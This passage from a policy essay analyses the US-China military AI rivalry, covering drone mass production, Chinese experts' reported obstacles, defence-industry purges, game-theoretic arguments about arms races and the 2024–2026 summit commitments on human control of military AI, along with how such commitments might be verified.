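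The large undersea drones are the hardest to judge. Radio barely works underwater, so they have to navigate and deal with surprises alone for long periods. They therefore depend on their software far more than the TB-001 does, and outsiders have almost no way to observe that software in use.

### Would mass production decide a war between machines?

Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus Defence and Space, thinks China's factories may matter more than its software alone. In an August 2026 RUSI commentary, *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, he argues that if machines do most of the fighting, the winner will be the country that can combine AI with robotics and build the result "by the million", and he believes that country is now China.

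Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories did. Chinese companies sold close to 90 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. The parts for Western robots cost nearly three times as much as those for Chinese robots. China also dominates the market for small commercial drones, where analysts usually credit DJI alone with well over half of world sales.

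American production looks poor by comparison. By mid-2026, suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under the Pentagon's drone initiative, while Ukraine built about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025. Urbanski also points to the war on Iran, in which the United States used about half its Patriot interceptors, partly because it had to fire missiles worth millions of dollars at drones worth thousands. An army that can keep sending cheap drones may therefore exhaust a much richer opponent.

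Magnets are his main example of a bottleneck. Every electric drone motor needs permanent magnets, and China makes 90 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the source. Since 2025, China has tightened export controls on rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets. The controls have already disrupted car makers in Germany and robot production at Tesla.

A large market share doesn't necessarily let China stop other countries from making military drones, though. If each of a quadcopter's four motors contains 5 grams of magnet, a million quadcopters would need 20 tonnes. The world makes well over 100,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year, so even if only 2 per cent were made outside China, that would be more than 2,000 tonnes. A government that gave its armed forces priority could probably find enough magnets for small drones. It would have more trouble replacing the Chinese factories that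 turn magnets into cheap motors, and larger weapons need more magnets and more specialized ones.

Jamming is a more serious problem for the argument. Kateryna Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation made Ukrainian attack drones about five times as likely to hit their targets. At that rate, 200,000 drones with it could score as many hits as a million without it. This doesn't refute Urbanski, whose formula includes AI, but it means that counting factories isn't enough to prove his argument. China would also need drones that can find their targets without a radio link, and the tenders show only that it is working on them.

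Software also limits the value of a stockpile. If the enemy learns to jam a design within weeks, as happens in Ukraine, a million stored drones could lose much of their value in the first month of a war. Quick redesign therefore matters more than the size of the initial stock. Chinese electronics companies are very good at this, but they would need reports from the front to know what to change, and the PLA would have to pass those reports to civilian engineers much faster than armies usually share secrets.

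Logistics depends on where the war is. Most small attack drones can't fly across the Taiwan Strait, so the PLA would have to carry them over contested water, along with batteries, warheads and operators. It could instead launch larger drones from the mainland, like the Shaheds that Russia fires at Ukraine. At roughly 200 kilograms each, a million of those would weigh 200,000 tonnes, and they would need launchers and crews. China could build many such drones, but building them by the million would be much harder than building that many quadcopters.

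Urbanski's argument is therefore strongest for a long war on land, where factories have time to replace losses and small drones can reach the enemy. In a short war at sea, the weapons already in place on the first day and the sensors that find their targets would matter more.

### Obstacles that Chinese experts describe

Many Chinese specialists see obstacles to the PLA's progress in military AI. For a 2024 study, CSET reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles. Officers and PLA researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Most of the specialists who compared China with the United States thought the United States was ahead. One article from a laboratory at Tsinghua University described China's use of AI in war as "still in its infancy", which was probably too harsh even then.

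The PLA's data was a common complaint. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has little combat data because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some authors suggested simulations, or methods that learn from a few examples. Urbanski thinks China may be able to buy the experience it lacks. Russia could perhaps supply some, but its data on hunting for vehicles in Ukrainian fields would be of little use for finding American submarines.

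The sensors and networks also had problems. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry group wrote that China made many kinds of sensors, but their quality was well below that of the best foreign ones. Other authors worried about how to tell warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. Drones produce more video than military networks can carry, and jamming can cut their links to the ground. Swarms make this harder because the drones must keep exchanging data with each other as well as with an operator.

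The authors also complained about weak standards and testing. If each manufacturer uses its own data formats and connections, one company's drone may be unable to send target data to another's missile. Testers can't try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some authors doubted that soldiers would trust systems whose reasoning nobody could explain, and poor testing makes that distrust reasonable.

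Some of these complaints are out of date, such as the claim that AI can't reason about abstract ideas. Today's models are far better at it. But better models don't solve problems such as undigitized paper records, poor radio transmission through seawater and a lack of combat data. In 2023 and 2024, the PLA asked for sharper sensor data, software to join incompatible networks and storage for ocean measurements. These requests closely match the older complaints, which suggests that the complaints were accurate and that the PLA has since been spending money to address them.

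The articles may overstate or understate the PLA's problems, because specialists who want funding tend to stress problems, while Chinese censorship discourages criticism of the PLA. CSET also notes that the American military seems to face similar difficulties with trust, data and secure networks. Those shared difficulties are therefore weak evidence of which country is ahead. The PLA's lack of combat data and its weaker sensors are better evidence of a Chinese disadvantage.

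### Purges and falling revenue

The chairmen of the Chinese arms company Norinco and the missile and drone maker CASC lost their seats in China's top political advisory body and later their jobs, according to The Wire China (2026). Shanshan Mei, a political scientist at RAND, told the publication that corruption investigations were "making the entire bureaucracy more careful". Rzeczpospolita reported that a court also found He Wenzhong, a deputy head of CETC, guilty of taking bribes and benefits worth 289 million yuan, or about $40 million. CETC won more of the AI contracts in CSET's study than any other state company.

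In 2024, reviews after leadership changes delayed projects at Norinco and CASC, and AVIC delivered military aircraft more slowly, according to SIPRI data reported by Taipei Times (2025). Norinco's arms revenue fell by 31 per cent that year, and the combined arms revenue of the eight Chinese companies in SIPRI's ranking fell by about 10 per cent.

The eight companies' revenue rose by 3.2 per cent in 2025 and Norinco's by 7.7 per cent, Sputnik reported. VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026) called this a recovery and a sign that China was pressing on with military modernization. The recovery was only partial, since the changes in 2024 and 2025 together leave the eight companies' revenue about 7 per cent below its 2023 level and Norinco's about a quarter below. Arms companies across Asia and Oceania grew by 7 per cent in 2025, more than twice as fast as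 the Chinese ones, according to Lopes da Silva.

Some of the fall came from lower prices, which benefits the PLA. It used to pay its main suppliers their costs plus a 5 per cent profit, so a company earned more when a weapon cost more to make. Rules introduced in 2019 brought more competition and harder bargaining, though bargaining can't explain the delays.

The purges also seem to have done little harm to AI purchases. The number of AI-related awards that CSET found kept rising in 2024, while the big arms companies' revenue was falling. A small software contract needs fewer senior signatures than a fighter programme, and a private supplier can fulfil it. The purges are more likely to hurt large drone programmes such as the GJ-11, which depend on the big state companies.

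### Who leads in what

There is no single ranking in military AI, because a country can be ahead in building drones but behind in directing them. The evidence also varies widely by function.

| Function | Likely leader | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to find and process targets in a large war | United States | Use of Maven against Iran | High |
| Capacity to build small drones and their parts | China | Commercial output, magnets, robots | High |
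| Using small drones under heavy jamming | Ukraine and Russia | Years of combat | High |
| Building the most capable AI models | United States | Performance of public models | Fairly high |
| Coordinating large swarms | Unclear | Tests, tenders and patents | Low |
| Finding submarines with AI | Unclear | Chinese requests, American secrecy | Low |

High confidence in the first row means only that American forces have more experience. The strike on the school in Minab is a reminder that a system can process targets quickly and still help to kill the wrong people. A lead in AI models helps an army only if the army uses them. Probasco and colleagues warn that the PLA could adopt AI more effectively than the American military even with somewhat weaker models.

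The two uncertain functions could matter most in a war over Taiwan. If China could reliably find American submarines, it would remove one of the main threats to an invasion fleet. Neither country would announce such a breakthrough. Public sources are also likely to miss Chinese successes more often than American ones, because American forces have used their systems in a recent war and the PLA has not.

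Outsiders could learn more by looking for repeat orders. Thousands of small trial contracts could mean that the PLA is adopting AI quickly, or that it tries many systems but keeps few. If the same units buy the same software again, in larger amounts and with contracts for training and maintenance, that would be good evidence that soldiers are using it.

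## Whether China's aims and spending justify an arms race

American officials often give China's progress in military AI as a reason for the United States to move faster. Few of them set out the whole argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China intends to dominate other countries through military AI.
2. China's spending shows that it is acting on this intention.
3. The side that leads in military AI gains a decisive advantage.
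4. Restraint would hand that lead to China.
5. The United States must therefore accelerate.

The claims about China's aims and budget mainly add urgency, because the third and fourth premises would support the conclusion even if those claims were false. If a lead were decisive and restraint meant losing it, a cautious government would race against any capable rival, whatever the rival wanted or spent.

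### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an *arms race*, rival states build up or improve their weapons quickly, each in response to what the other does or may do next. The strategist Colin Gray gave a similar definition in 1971. Fast growth alone doesn't make an arms race, since two states might both buy drones only because the war in Ukraine showed that drones work.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American analyst Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not qualify as an arms race because countries were spending too little on it. American spending plans have grown enormously since then, but Congress seems unlikely to fund most of them. China's defence budget has grown steadily, by about 7 per cent a year. The language used on both sides fits the definition of an arms race better than the budgets do. Hegseth calls the contest "a race", and PLA theorists write about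 overtaking.

A *security dilemma* arises when each side's defensive steps look offensive to the other. Suppose the United States sends armed drone boats to the waters around Taiwan to stop an invasion. Chinese planners can't rule out that the boats would blockade Chinese ports, so they order more missiles. American planners see the missiles as preparation for an invasion and order more boats, and the buildup can continue even if neither side wants a war.

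Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Military AI meets the second condition, because software that finds ships for a defender also finds them for an attacker.

### China's intentions and spending

The case for an arms race rests partly on the claim that China seeks military dominance through AI. Bassler and Noon came close to this claim in 2021, when they wrote that China believes it is racing towards such dominance. Governments seldom announce aims like this, so planners have to judge China by what it is preparing to do. However, China's official texts set no such goal and repeatedly disavow hegemony.

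Someone who accepts that objection can still reply that regional superiority is bad enough, because a PLA able to defeat American forces around Taiwan would be a serious threat even if China had no ambitions in the Atlantic. This is a good reply, but it replaces the premise with a weaker one. A Chinese plan to win one regional war is a reason to prepare for that war, for example with missiles that could sink an invasion fleet, but not to seek a lead in every military use of AI.

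The figures usually cited for the second premise come from Jackie Deal and Mackenzie Eaglen. Deal's consultancy estimated that China now buys slightly more weapons than the United States, and Eaglen estimated that China's total military budget is close to the American one. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham object that China spends less than 40 per cent as much as the United States when both totals cover the same costs.

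Defenders of the premise can answer that China keeps some of its spending secret and that its huge drone industry gives the PLA more for its money. Both points are fair, but they show only that China may be stronger than its budget suggests, not what it would use that strength for. The PLA would buy many of the same drones and sensors whether it meant to defend its coast, take Taiwan or dominate the Pacific. And if heavy spending proved that a country intended to dominate, the same reasoning would apply even more to the United States, which spends more than China.

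### Whether a lead is decisive and restraint would lose it

President Trump stated the third premise bluntly in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI wins". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes the remark and lists the advantages AI might bring, from faster intelligence analysis to drones that find their own targets. The premise is stronger because AI now helps to build better AI, so a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing.

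Takagi's comparison with the bombing enthusiasts of the 1920s is the best objection, because no invention has decided a major war by itself. The war on Iran also supports this objection. American forces had far better AI than Iran, yet American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme had not succeeded by November, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

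A defender of an arms race could rightly reply that Iran was a test of what air strikes can achieve, not of what an AI lead would do against another great power. A lead in one task, such as finding submarines, might decide a battle for Taiwan. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. If one of them learned to find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, its lead would put it in danger, because the other would have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

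Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a version of the fourth premise. He told CNBC in November that keeping American AI companies ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss ways to slow AI development together. It concedes that the talks won't produce a treaty soon, but thinks not trying would be more foolish.

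Lonergan objects more narrowly that dialogues and incident channels leave each country's AI research, and the balance between them, unchanged, so at least some cooperation does not sacrifice a lead. A critic could fairly reply that a hotline preserves the lead only because it restrains nothing, but this criticism applies less to testing. Finding a fault before a war may take longer than is possible in a race, yet a targeting system that confuses a school with a barracks adds little to anyone's lead. The fourth premise is plausible for a one-sided halt in an important technology, but not for careful testing or for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

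Someone who accepted all four premises would still have to decide what to accelerate, because more drones would help little if jamming stopped them.

### When racing pays

In game theory, whether a state should race depends heavily on the value of a lead. In the table below, each state either restrains its military AI or races. The first number in each cell is the outcome for the United States and the second is China's, with higher numbers better. The numbers are invented and assume that a lead is very valuable.

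| Lead very valuable | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is the *dominant* choice, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both showed restraint. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and a promise alone won't solve it, because each side gains by breaking it.

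Now suppose a lead is worth less, perhaps because the rival copies it quickly or systems rushed into service fail. Racing against a restrained rival then brings 2 instead of 4.

| Lead less valuable | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best by doing what the other does. An agreement could hold, because a state that broke it would see its payoff fall from 3 to 2. But it could still collapse if either side feared that the other would break it. With these payoffs, the United States should show restraint only if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

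### What an overestimate of the rival does

When a lead in military AI is very valuable, racing is the better choice at any level of Chinese effort, so estimates of China's spending don't affect the decision. They matter only when an agreement is possible. People who cite China's budget as a reason to race are therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a lower figure could justify restraint.

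Suppose an American planner values mutual restraint at 3, a lead over China at 2, a race between both countries at 1, and restraint while China races at 0. If the planner thinks China is 70 per cent likely to restrain, restraint is worth 2.1 on average (0.7 × 3) and racing 1.7 (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1), so the planner restrains. A new study then reports that China spends nearly as much as the United States, and the planner lowers the chance to 40 per cent. Restraint is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the planner races. If the study was wrong, the United States has given up a likely 3 and will probably get 1, because China is likely to race in response. A later study may then correctly report high Chinese spending, which would make the first study seem to have been right.

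An overestimate can have the same effect without changing the planner's view of China's intentions, because being caught unprepared looks worse against a rival that seems stronger. If the value of that outcome falls from 0 to −2, a planner who is 70 per cent sure that China will show restraint can expect 1.5 from restraint and 1.7 from racing. Restraint would be the better choice only if the planner were more than 75 per cent sure.

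Something similar happened in the Cold War. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then Kennedy had sped up the American missile programme. The Soviet Union went on to build more than 1,000 such missiles within the decade, though it is hard to say how many it would have built without the American buildup.

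Underestimates are dangerous too. A planner who wrongly trusted China to show restraint would get 0, the worst result in either table. A wide, honest range for Chinese spending is therefore more useful to a planner than a low figure chosen to calm people.

### The same argument from Beijing

A Chinese planner could make the argument from American documents and budgets:

1. The United States intends to dominate through military AI. Its defence secretary has ordered "military AI dominance", and its president has promised a lasting advantage over all adversaries.
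2. Its spending shows that it is acting on this. It spends almost three times as much on its armed forces as China does and has requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in one year.
3. The side that leads gains a decisive advantage, as the American president himself says.
4. Restraint would lock in the American lead, because Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips even while it talks about safety.
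5. China must therefore accelerate.

The first premise is stronger than its American counterpart because the planner can quote it rather than infer it. The second is also stronger on total spending, though Congress will probably not grant the $53.6 billion. The third is the same in both versions. For the fourth, the planner could point out that, as AsiaOne reported, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in November.

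An American official would answer that the two countries want different things. China refuses to rule out force to take Taiwan, while the United States mostly wants to keep the present arrangement. This is a serious reply because it makes some Chinese preparations look less defensive. But it will not persuade a Chinese planner, because Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and sees American forces nearby as the intruders.

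Chinese commentators already see American caution as weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and other commentators believed Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected tighter American controls, which they thought would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, controls meant to preserve the American lead would also reduce China's dependence on American technology.

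The Chinese version of the argument is therefore no weaker than the American one. If each government accepts its own version, both will race, and each can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in 2024, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that they failed to produce meaningful progress. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The White House account also mentioned developing military AI prudently and responsibly, but that statement included no criteria for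 judging whether either military had done so.

Neither leader gave up much by agreeing to the nuclear statement, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. The statement was therefore easy to agree on and is likely to last.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the May summit in Beijing, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged. The September summit in Washington produced more on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI". Neither makes clear what counts as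 an incident. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

There is less of a written record of what followed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he limited the point to "major military actions". The broader version would cover a homing drone that attacks a truck, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start a campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who presses a button every few seconds is involved.

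Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

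| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | American readout, echoed in the Chinese summary |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Written statements from both governments |
| September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication, still to be concluded | Chinese written list |
| November 2026 | AI to remain under human control | Chinese readout, as something Xi called for |
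| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions or major actions | Bessent's interview |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |

In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure human control of AI. This is a proposal about AI in general and does not confirm what Bessent described.

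In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), Lora Saalman and Fei Su see the September summit as a marked change from the Biden years. Biden and Xi had discussed AI on the margins of Asia-Pacific economic meetings, with diplomats handling most of the work. Trump and Xi held dedicated summits that included trade officials and technology executives. Saalman and Su think this helped the two governments agree on more concrete mechanisms. They also see Xi's decision to go straight to Washington while the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York as a sign of how much he valued direct talks.

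The change in format did not last, since the Shenzhen meeting again took place around an Asia-Pacific economic gathering. The change in participants has a drawback for military AI, because trade officials and chief executives know much about chips and models but don't command drones. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting existing military channels, including the Defense Telephone Link, for incidents involving weapons.

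A hotline may go unanswered in a crisis. When an American official tried to use the Defense Telephone Link during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the PLA did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. China had also suspended several military dialogues in 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from experts in both countries that if one country's AI system launched a cyber operation, the other government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

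Wider negotiations are even slower. A UN committee voted on 30 October to hold talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, but states have not agreed what those talks should produce, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

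### What inspectors could check

Lonergan points out that the new dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement, so she classes them as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, relied on inspectors who could count missiles and warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

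Inspectors could count large drones in much the same way. Satellites can photograph factories, hangars and launch sites, and a drone's size gives a rough idea of its range and payload. But autonomy depends on software and orders, so an inspector who examined the airframe of an Altius or a V2U could not tell whether its owner would let it attack in a war without a person's approval.

One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A government could register the fingerprint of its approved software, and inspectors could compare it with the software on a sample of drones. A match would show that those drones carried the approved version that day, but the owner could install different software after the inspectors left. Inspectors also would not learn what the approved version could do unless they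 studied its source code, which few armies would allow because an enemy could use that access to find weaknesses.

The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. If the numbers in the first payoff table are yearly results, keeping an agreement for six years earns each side 18. A state that cheats from the start earns 4 a year until the other side notices, and then 1 a year while both race. If the other side notices after one year, the cheat earns a total of 9. Cheating earns more than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for more than four years. (A state that knew exactly when the rivalry would end could gain by cheating just before, but real rivals don't know this.) A secret fleet of large drones would probably not stay hidden that long, but a secret software update might, because it takes minutes to install and leaves no mark on the outside.

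Governments could instead check how weapons are used. In exercises, outsiders can sometimes see how many operators control a group of drones, or notice that the drones keep attacking after their radio links go silent. Radio silence doesn't prove that the drones are acting autonomously, since operators can control some drones through an optical fibre. After an accident, the two sides could exchange weapon records showing what the sensors detected and who approved the strike. A dishonest government could falsify its records, but it would have to make them consistent with what the other side's sensors recorded.

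Some promises need little inspection because breaking them brings no benefit, and the clearest example is a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Perry World House thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other areas of either field. One Chinese expert quoted in *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* also wants the talks to cover red lines for AI in nuclear command. The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch but not the software that may inform it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning has formal control but little chance to check the warning. The two governments could tell each other how people confirm such a warning without revealing the software that produced it.
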